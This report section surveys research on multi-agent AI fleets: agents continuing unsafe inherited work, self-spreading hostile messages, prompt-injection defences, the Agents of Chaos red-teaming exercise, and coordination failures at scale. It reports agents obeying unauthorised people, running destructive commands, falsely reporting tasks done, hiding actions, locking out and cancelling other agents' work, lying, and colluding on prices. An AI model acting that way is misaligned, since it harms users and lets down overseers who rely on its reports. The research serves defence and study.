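In a more recent experiment, Wu and colleagues measured how agents respond to unsafe work that another agent has begun. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20 (September 2026), has 20 scenarios, including customer refunds, medical records and software releases. Each agent faced every scenario in three versions: a normal task, a direct request to do something prohibited, and a half-finished piece of work in which another agent was about to do the prohibited thing. In the last version, the only new instruction was to continue. A protected log recorded whether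 the agent carried out the harmful action.

| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Another agent's unsafe work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harm rose from 0–5% on normal tasks to 40–95% after exposure. The models also did more harm when they inherited unfinished work than when they were asked directly. The difference was only 5 percentage points for Qwen, because it usually obeyed the direct request anyway, but 30 to 45 points for the other three models. A test of whether an agent refuses bad requests can therefore make it look safer than it is.

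Wu and colleagues say that these results show susceptibility, not an autonomous cascade. A modified model with weakened safeguards wrote the unsafe work, and the researchers inserted it. No agent had to find another agent, persuade it or pass anything on. Using 0.4 or 0.95 as the chance of adoption in the formula for R would be a mistake, because messages between working agents may be much less persuasive than a prepared history. Each model also ran each version of a scenario only once. A model that does no harm in 20 normal tasks could still have a true rate of harm of up to about 14%.

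The researchers also cut the unsafe work short at various points and gave the partial work to two of the models. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the partial work contained a complete action, and in none of the other 38. DeepSeek did no harm, but it never fixed the problem. It ran out of time in 22 of 60 cases and left the other 38 unresolved. As in the refund simulation, a test should also check that the work gets done.

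These results suggest removing unfinished actions from work that passes between agents, or requiring fresh permission before the next agent carries them out. Wu and colleagues recommend checking permission again but haven't tested how well it works.

The researchers looked separately at contacts, the first factor in R. They examined 14 ways of running agent tests in which agents working on different tasks are supposed to be isolated from each other. In one widely used default setup, a program in one agent's container could read a message from another's. Switching off the receiving container's network closed the route. The researchers supplied the address themselves, so the check shows that a route existed, but not that agents would have found it. A company can easily run the same check on its own fleet by writing a random string in one agent's environment and trying to read it from another's.

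### Is spread easy to stop?

The best evidence for optimism comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers tried to create ideas that agents would adopt and pass on. One experiment used a team of six coding agents, one of which started out affected. In another, pairs of agents met briefly and then lost their conversation history, so an idea survived only if the agents wrote it down. The researchers used automated search to improve the messages over many attempts, and some of the resulting messages kept spreading over ten successive meetings.

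Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. In the coding team, an ideology about AI ruling over people took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models weren't always safer, though. When the message asked agents to take a specific action instead of adopting a belief, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, a much smaller model, while Sonnet refused to pass anything on.

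The message spread much more often when agents stored it in the file containing their standing instructions, which they reread at the start of every session. These agents convinced the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere, mostly because the latter overlooked it later. An agent in the first group needs two meetings to produce more than one new adopter on average, while one in the second needs six. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions therefore looks like an easy and effective protection.

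Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions was even simpler and worked better. It stopped nearly all spread, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would get past it. Some warned agents also persuaded affected ones to delete the message, which speeds up correction. Agents with a job to do were less susceptible than idle ones. In a copy of a social network for agents, where posts compete for attention, the same search methods failed to produce a message that spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

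Another possible reading, from Anderson's August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, is that the result partly reflects how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. Researchers can't easily guess which ideas would arise and catch on in a real fleet. The messages in the experiment came from automated search, and many of them sounded like science fiction. The agents also began with nearly empty memories and little else to think about, which could have made them easier to affect than agents in a company. The experiment may therefore overestimate or underestimate real spread.

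Of these results, the warning's success is probably the least likely to hold in other settings. The warning tells agents to look for ideas that promote their own spread, but a hostile message can look like ordinary office information. The note saying that the shop no longer requires returns contains no request to pass it on. The made-up mailing list in the AI Village spread without an attacker. A warning about strange ideas seems unlikely to have helped in either case.

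Another recent experiment found protections less effective. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents left notes that passed harmful goals to later agents. The goals survived 100 unrelated sessions, and every frontier model in the study could pass them on. A Claude Opus model that audited the notes cut the rate of spread from 71% to 34%. Removing the agents' memory cut it to 11%, and the remaining spread went through files. If the auditor reduced R in the same proportion, an R of 2 would fall to about 0.96, just below 1, so a slightly more persuasive message or a slightly slower reset would bring the outbreaks back.

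Both studies can be right, since they tested different messages in different settings. Together they suggest that a company should add a warning, which takes almost no effort, but shouldn't rely on it alone.

### What defences cost

An agent that distrusts every unusual message is safe from many attacks but hard to work with. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, sent one of them a dangerous instruction, and counted how often the team avoided carrying it out. They ran this test 36 times for each combination of defence and model. In a separate test, they counted how many odd but harmless requests the agents accepted.

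As a defence, the researchers gave agents either general safety instructions or a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely refused an unrelated hostile request. Each defence had a passive version, which was only about refusing, and an active version, which also encouraged agents to stop the spread, for example by warning others. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Runs without the dangerous action | Harmless requests accepted |
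|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions made agents refuse many more harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of them without a defence and only 16.7% with active instructions. The vaccines barely reduced acceptance on average, and the active vaccine protected the team at least as well as the instructions did. This may be because an example of good behaviour shows an agent what a real attack looks like, while a general instruction to be careful does not.

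All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at telling an odd request from a dangerous one. The effects also varied between models. GPT-3.5 carried out the dangerous action more often with safety instructions than without them, although 36 runs are too few to be sure. Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of teamwork, so Peigné and colleagues suggest measuring the results of the team's work directly.

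The trade-off would matter in the refund exercise. After the kettle recall, the shop might reasonably tell its agents to refund customers without waiting for the kettles to come back. A suspicious agent would struggle to tell that genuine instruction from the hostile note. If the agents reject both, the shop stops the attack but leaves thousands of customers waiting for refunds.

Defences in the software around the agents can prevent some of this. The shop could allow only the head of customer service to change the refund policy and have the payment system check for that approval, so the agents wouldn't have to judge whether a note sounded suspicious. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 types of attack on a system of six agents. Four such defences together cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Lee and Tiwari tried labelling every message that came from another agent,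 so that the receiving agent wouldn't mistake it for a user's instruction. The label wasn't enough alone, but it worked well alongside other protections.

Cleaning up after an outbreak is disruptive too. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that if an operator resets affected agents one by one, those not yet reset can pass the hostile input back to them. The operator may have to pause a large part of the fleet and clear its shared files at the same time.

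### People attacking live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week red-teaming exercise, in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a small group of live agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5, and each had its own virtual machine, email account and lasting memory. They could message people and, in some cases, other agents through the chat service Discord.

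The researchers describe eleven case studies and count at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In the first case, a researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a secret and then to delete an email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually reset its own email setup and lost access to its mail.

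Shapira and colleagues also report some attacks that failed, which is useful because a list of successes alone makes agents look defenceless. They didn't try to estimate how often attacks succeed, and eleven selected cases can't provide a rate. The setup was also unusually open. Some agents had full control of their machines, and the researchers ignored the software's advice against letting untrusted people message an agent. The results show what can go wrong in such a setup, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a well-protected company.

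They are also weak evidence about self-sustaining spread. People started most of what the agents did, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. With so few contacts between agents, R might have been low even if every agent was easy to compromise.

But the exercise did reveal a problem with measuring correction. In several cases, an agent said it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An operator who asks affected agents to delete a hostile note should therefore check the files rather than rely on the agents' replies. Otherwise, the note may still be there, and the outbreak will last longer than the operator estimates.

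### Estimating R for a real fleet

A company could estimate its own R in a sandbox. The tester gives one agent a harmless instruction, such as adding a certain word to the end of every note, and counts how many other agents start doing it because of that agent. The count runs for as long as the company normally takes to find and reset an affected agent. The tester then restores the sandbox and repeats the test with a different agent.

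Suppose 50 such trials produce 30 new adopters, so R is about 0.6. If adoptions are independent, the 95% range is roughly 0.4 to 0.86, so outbreaks should die out. If 25 of the 30 came from a single supervisor, the average would be misleading, and the company should protect that supervisor first.

A harmless instruction probably spreads more easily than a harmful one, as it did in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, which would make this estimate too high. But the true figure could be higher than the estimate if an attacker keeps rewriting a message until it works. The tester should therefore repeat the trials with several instructions, including some that look like ordinary company policy, and use the highest result when deciding how quickly the fleet must be able to reset its agents.

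## How can a fleet fail when every agent is working and no one attacks it?

A fleet can fail without a fault or an attacker when choices that make sense for each agent add up to a bad result. In experiments, copies of one model crowded onto the same server, agents with incompatible instructions obstructed each other, and teams overlooked problems that a single agent would have caught.

### Similar agents make the same choice

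Copies of one model with similar instructions and histories tend to reason alike, even when a task leaves them a lot of freedom. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same moment. Each could create a branch (a separate line of changes to the shared code) and give it any name, and 18 chose the same one.

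The habit that leads to shared names does more harm when a resource is scarce. Anthropic also asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote small programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, which helps an agent only as long as the others don't do the same. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

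The 2.4 million comes from a single run, so it isn't a typical figure. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. A company that runs thousands of copies of one design has less of this variety to rely on.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured the effect more carefully. Each agent had one job to send to one of two simulated servers. In the final round of the main test, nine jobs were left. Server A had just recovered from a failure and could complete six of them, and B could complete two. The agents saw a record of a successful request to A, but not each other's choices. Seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs. If all nine go to A, it completes six and B sits idle.

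Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. If each agent had picked A at random with 74% probability, they would have completed 7.4 on average. Most groups wasted a quarter of the capacity even though the agents' information was correct.

One remedy was to give each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for. This raised Sol's average from 6 jobs to 7.25 and Gemini's from about 5 to 7.25. Giving all nine agents the same number lowered Sol's average to 5.1, because whole groups sometimes moved to B together. The numbers hardly affected Claude Haiku 5.5, which needed an explicit rule about which numbers should go to which server. A simulation should therefore give agents the identifiers they will have in real use, since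 identical test copies might crowd together more than the real fleet would.

Similarity between agents can also remove competition that a company relies on. Anthropic put three to eight seller agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A company that collects bids from several agents should check that the agents are competing.

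### Retries can keep an overload going

A program that gets no answer in time usually sends its request again. When a surge of requests has overloaded a system, these retries add to the load, so more requests time out and cause more retries. This loop can continue after the surge has ended. Engineers call this a metastable failure, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines as a temporary failure whose effect persists after its cause has gone.

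Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, produced such a failure in software that runs a language model for many callers. Calls arrived at 60% of the system's capacity, then at 2.7 times its capacity for 107 seconds, then at 60% again. The excess during the surge, 1.7 times capacity, left about 182 seconds of work in the queue (1.7 × 107). With 40% of its capacity free afterward, the system should need about 455 seconds to catch up (182 ÷ 0.4). Without retries, service recovered after 480 to 540 seconds.

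With retries on, each caller gave up after two minutes and tried up to three more times. If every call is attempted four times, calls arriving at 60% of capacity create a load of 240% of capacity. None of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge got an answer.

Cancelling work for callers that had given up never restored service on its own, and only 12% to 38% of the later calls got an answer. Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts restored service, though many calls from the surge went unanswered. Attaching each retry to the work already under way for the same call did better, since every call from the surge onwards got an answer, although some were late.

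As a rough rule, an overload can sustain itself if the normal load multiplied by the number of attempts per request exceeds capacity. The smaller refund shop normally gets 300 claims an hour and can decide 600. If intake agents sent every unanswered claim four times, the decision agents would face 1,200 an hour, twice their limit, even after a surge had passed. With two attempts they would face 600, which would leave no room to clear a backlog.

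A similar trap exists without retries, because servers save work by keeping agents' recent histories in memory. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) reports tests in which reading a typical prompt took about 0.15 seconds if its history was in memory and about 2 seconds if it wasn't. When a burst of extra sessions fills the memory, each step slows down, so sessions last longer and more of them compete for space.

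Huang and Liu ran 12 pairs of simulations with the same normal workload and added a five-minute burst to one run in each pair. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded until the end of its 90 minutes. In two others, both runs degraded, so a server near its limit can also degrade without a burst. Turning away new sessions restored one of seven degraded runs, while pausing sessions already in progress restored all seven. A load test that stops when the burst ends would record only a temporary slowdown.

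### Incompatible instructions

Anthropic had seen agents clash in real use and designed an experiment to study this. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite one Python program, each in a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. They worked for up to four hours on a machine they all controlled, and Anthropic ran 120 such episodes for each model.

Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose. They blocked or undid each other's work, and some hid what they were doing. A test that measured only whether an agent completed its own rewrite might have given the most aggressive agent the best score.

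Episodes ended in one of four ways: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, the agents agreed on a truce, or the conflict was never settled. Truces ended 98% of the episodes with Claude Mythos 5, the most capable model tested. In most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled. Agents that reached a truce usually realised that the others were not enemies and that their orders conflicted. Many apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human to decide.

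The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was. In some of its episodes, one agent locked the others out, then let them back in and agreed to a truce. In several, the agents chose a programming language by testing which ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. The contests were peaceful, but no person had chosen the language. A test should record what happened before a truce and whether the agents consulted anyone.

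Most conflicts inside a company will be milder, such as several people's agents needing the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated several environments, including one in which 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%.

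Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher, so a group score alone would reward behaviour that the researchers' colleagues would probably resent. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size.

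### Work that nobody owns

People tend to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams that shared a single goal.

In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Twenty-eight of the patients had it. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of cases requires treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between them.

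Either one agent wrote the whole program or a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one team task is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another.

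Srinivasan and colleagues then had a model read the transcripts to see whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often, because coders tended to stay within their own part of the work. Statistically, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap on the news task, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Even the 84% doesn't show that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than controlling them. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels.

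The researchers tried several remedies. A safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change anyone's part of it. A safety document was a list of requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across five Claude models.

| | Sepsis | News |
|---|---:|---:|
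| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Only the combination of lead and document worked fairly well on both tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program did not close the gap either. A company that wants the whole result checked should probably assign one agent to do it and give that agent the power to act.

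The goals conflicted by design, so a team with a lower safety score usually saved more money or attracted more views. The scores therefore reflect how a team traded safety against its other goals, as well as how it failed. Worryingly, dividing the work changed that tradeoff without anyone deciding that it should.

### Facts that never come together

Information can also get lost when each agent holds only some of it. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and vote on two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four had favoured the worse option, while individual agents held other facts that should have changed the decision.

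A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Across 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time. The other models' groups did worse than a coin toss because the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer. Human groups make the same mistake when members keep a fact to themselves or drop it once the others seem to agree.

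Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter could make them easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62% as that scout lied more often.

Sharing the facts may not be enough either. Paliskara and colleagues simulated a fully booked clinic where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. Each urgent patient's details arrived over several calls, and each caller had a separate agent. Teams of Opus 5 agents handled 70% of the urgent cases correctly, while a single agent that took every call handled 85% correctly. In 80% of the cases the teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but no agent had booked the patient. Clearer instructions raised the teams' success rate across all versions of the task from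 70.5% to 95.3%. These included instructions to act on information from any caller and to book before ending the call.

### A town whose prices hardly moved

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents. The agents worked, shopped and talked, and those who owned businesses could change their prices and wages. When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose 4.6-fold. Wages rose by only 3%, which could be chance, and owners changed the prices of only about 0.3% of menu items.

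Money given directly to agents hardly moved either. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7% of it 13 simulated days later. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

About 96% of the agents' tool calls succeeded, excluding the social tools. But owners rarely changed prices, using the tool for it about 18 times in roughly 28,000 calls per run. The agents also kept sending invitations to talk, even though a limit on conversations made at least 94% of them fail.

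Regmi and colleagues studied one town, with nine runs for each main condition, and say that the simulation's design partly explains why prices stayed the same, so their results don't show that agent economies always behave this way. But a company's fleet could also do its tasks well while ignoring a change in the world around it. The refund agents might process thousands of claims for a faulty kettle without ever suggesting that the shop stop selling it.

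Replacing the model behind the agents changed every outcome the researchers compared and cut median wealth by 23%, so a company that changes its fleet's model should repeat its fleet tests. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but six matched pairs of runs are few enough that a modest effect could easily go undetected.

### The same model among different neighbours

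An agent's behaviour may also depend on which other models it works with. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI, which builds agent systems for businesses, ran five simulated worlds of ten agents each for 15 days. All the worlds had the same rules, which banned theft, violence and arson. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

All ten Claude agents survived in their own world and committed no recorded crimes. All ten Grok agents died within four days. In the mixed world, three of the ten agents survived. The table shows the share of each model's actions that were acts of violence, theft or arson.

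| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed world |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The largest change was an improvement in Grok. According to the news site Verdict, Emergence's announcement emphasised that Claude agents had turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed world, but the paper reports three offences in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents. Emergence's chief executive argues that safeguards inside models can't be enough and that companies need a separate layer of protection. Emergence sells agent systems, so it may benefit from that conclusion.

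Akkil and colleagues are more careful and don't claim that the mixture caused the differences. They report one representative run for each world. The mixed world had only two or three agents per model, so a single agent's history could change a model's rate. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences in that world. The models were also old, cheap versions. The study gives a company reason to test the mixture it will use, but is poor evidence of how much mixing matters.

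It also shows how a safety measure can mislead. The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent that still had credits claimed to have none when asking others for some.

### Designing tests for a healthy fleet

The refund shop could test for these failures without faults or hostile messages, beginning by varying the load. If claims triple to 900 an hour for one hour, the smaller fleet falls 300 behind. Once claims return to normal, it can handle 300 extra an hour, so it should catch up in about an hour. A backlog that remains after two hours suggests that something else, such as repeated claims, is sustaining it.

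The shop should also vary the models and the goals. For example, it could run the decision agents on one model and then on two, and tell some agents to keep refunds low and others to clear the queue. Mixing models won't always help. In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents running on very small models competed for a limited resource. Variety combined with learning led to more overload than independent random choices when the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and to less when it could serve more. Those models only predicted how many agents would try next, so the threshold may not apply to a working fleet, but the shop should test each mixture with both scarce and ample capacity.

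Three levels of load, two mixtures of models and two sets of goals make 12 conditions. Running each condition 30 times would cost $7,200, at the illustrative $20 a run for 100 agents.

Each run needs a score for the fleet as well as for every agent. The shop could measure the money wrongly paid out, the age of the oldest unanswered claim, and whether any agent reported the faulty kettle to a person. It should also count how often agents cancelled each other's work, because the totals can look good even when this happens. It could also give a small batch of the same claims to one agent working alone. If that agent notices the problem and the fleet doesn't, the shop should change how the agents divide the work before it looks for a better model.

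## Do results from small or simulated fleets hold for large real ones?

A company that tests 100 agents in a sandbox and then deploys 10,000 assumes that its results will hold for a larger fleet and under real conditions. Either assumption can fail on its own. A sandbox test with 10,000 agents may still use unrealistic customers, and a live trial with 100 agents is still much smaller than the planned fleet.

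### What grows, and how fast

The table extends the refund shop example. It assumes that the bank accepts at most 10,000 refunds an hour and that each agent reads one 100-token message an hour from every other agent.

| | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refunds issued in a normal hour | 240 | 24,000 |
| Tokens spent reading messages each hour | 990,000 | about 10 billion |
| Refunds the bank turns away each hour | 0 | 14,000 |
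| Independent opinions, if agents' answers have a correlation of 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

Refunds grow in proportion to the fleet, so a small test predicts them well. The amount of text the agents read grows with the square of the fleet's size. At $1 per million tokens, reading costs about $1 an hour in the small fleet and $10,000 in the large one. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same quadratic growth in real teams. Performance in that study rose with the number of agents, then fell.

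The bank's limit has no effect until the fleet reaches about 4,200 agents, so tests with 100, 1,000 or even 4,000 agents would show no queue. A tester who can't afford to run 10,000 agents can shrink the limit instead. A simulated bank that accepts only 100 refunds an hour puts 100 agents under the same pressure. This works only for limits the tester knows about. In July 2026, heavy use by OpenAI's agents knocked out an internal service they shared, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

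The last row uses a formula from Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. If each pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, then *N* agents are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of agents is worth more than two. In their experiments, 30 agents that debated hard multiple-choice questions produced about as much variety as 1.2 independent agents. Most of the models were small, and teams that mixed three of them did better. A shop that asks 10,000 copies of one agent to vote on a policy may still learn little more than it would from ten.

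### Software teams of 10 to 80 agents

Anthropic varied team size on a task where agents depend on each other's work. Each team had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. The agents had their own virtual machines and shared a forum and a code repository. They changed the code by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect once someone merges them.

As the teams grew from 10 agents to 80, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests. The share fell steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, the teams using these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

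Agents running two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of the pull requests they opened, mainly because they hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so changes rarely conflicted. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared a good deal of code and still merged most of their pull requests. Telling agents to form their own teams, assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

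The merged share measures coordination rather than quality, and every team's game was bad. But the results still give reasons to be careful about extrapolating. The effect of team size depended heavily on the model, and the newer models' success relied on agents being able to divide the task into separate files. Refund agents that all update the same order records can't avoid conflicts so easily.

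Results are easier to project to larger fleets when the work divides cleanly. In another of Anthropic's tests, 45 coordinating Mythos Preview agents found 266 security flaws in open-source software using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the coordinating agents' finds were in places the separate agents had not been told to search. Excluding those flaws, the two approaches found a similar number per token.

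### Outcomes that change with group size

A larger group can also settle on a different outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents meet in random pairs and choose one of two words, with points for matching. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. That allows only 1,365 different memories, so the researchers could record a model's preferences for each one and then simulate large groups without calling the model again. Running the models directly gave very similar results.

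Small groups of agents could settle on whichever word took an early lead by chance, but large groups settled on the same word every time. The size at which this happened ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, a single Llama agent preferred one word but groups of six or more settled on the other, so a test with five agents would have given the wrong result for larger groups.

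These were older models playing a very simple game, and larger groups don't always agree more readily. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that consensus became extremely unlikely above a critical group size, which was larger for more capable models. Flint and colleagues think their results differed because their agents saw one partner at a time, while the agents in that study saw the whole group. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) also found that valid agreement became less common as groups grew, mostly because the agents stalled or ran out of time.

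Some behaviour carries over from small fleets to larger ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* tested three models in groups of 20 to 500. The agents responded to a majority in much the same way at every size, though the majority's influence was slightly stronger in some larger groups. The paper's warning about groups becoming trapped in a harmful position therefore probably applies to groups of several hundred too.

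Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, offers a rule for when a simplified model of a large group of agents should work. The model replaces each agent with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of a language model's decisions. If every agent reacts to the same fleet-wide number, such as the total backlog, the error shrinks with the square root of the fleet's size, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 cuts it to a tenth. If agents react to their own team or neighbours, the error stops shrinking as the fleet gets larger and may grow.

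Itkin tested this mainly on reconstructions of published social simulations, and two of the predictions failed, so it is only a guide. It suggests that the refund shop should keep the real pattern of teams and shared files in a scaled-down test. Replacing that pattern with 100 agents that all see the same information could remove the effect the shop wants to study.

### Simulated populations of thousands to a billion

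The largest simulations have far more agents than any company's fleet, but most of them imitate people. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a social media simulator that supports up to a million agents. When the researchers compared it with 198 real cases of posts spreading on Twitter, the simulated spread had a typical error of about 30%. Simulated posts reached about the right number of users, but their chains of reposts were too short.

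Those real cases involved 100 to 700 users each, so we can learn little from the comparison about a million agents. In the million-agent run, ordinary agents each had a 1% chance of becoming active at each of 60 steps, so 55% of these agents never did anything. A run like this is a useful test of whether software can keep track of a million accounts, but a company whose agents work all day would put a very different load on its systems.

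In OASIS, group size did affect how agents responded to false posts. An initial dislike had no visible influence on the replies in a group of 100, but a clear one in a group of 10,000. Yang and colleagues also compared agents with human data in a related test on ordinary comments. The agents copied an initial dislike, while people tended to correct it, so a large simulated crowd may be more suggestible than a real one.

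Later projects have added more agents or more realistic surroundings. AgentSociety places over 10,000 agents in a simulated city where they travel, work and shop, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). That survey warns that familiar social behaviour in such simulations may come from descriptions in the models' training data rather than from the agents' interactions. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reaches a billion agents by replacing many calls to full models with calls to smaller models trained to imitate them. Its agents' profiles come from the World Values Survey, a study of people's beliefs in many countries, but realistic profiles don't show that the agents will interact realistically.

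*SocioVerse2* (2026) compares its various simulations with observed opinion trends, census data, past procurement results, official statistics and market data. The simulations did less well on tasks that needed exact arithmetic or fine control. A fleet simulation should leave exact calculations to ordinary code, as the refund program does with its backlog.

A smaller study, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), made a more thorough comparison. It ran a 30-day simulation of a technology forum 30 times and compared the results with 30 separate months of real posts. The numbers of users and new discussions were similar, but the simulated discussions were longer, and their opening posts were more toxic than the real ones while their comments were less toxic. Checking only the number of active users would have missed these differences.

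### Why a simulated fleet may behave differently

Simulated agents and customers are often too alike. *Bias Cascade* (2026) cites research in which models' answers matched the human average but varied too little and underrepresented minority views. The refund shop might get its simulated customers' average patience right but include nobody who writes 40 times in an hour, even though a few such customers could create much of the load.

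Small choices by the designers can also change the result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a repeated game in which they could cooperate or betray each other. Describing the same strategic character in prose, a bulleted list or a table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but another model's by only one. Testers should therefore rewrite the agents' instructions in a few equivalent ways and check whether the conclusion still holds.

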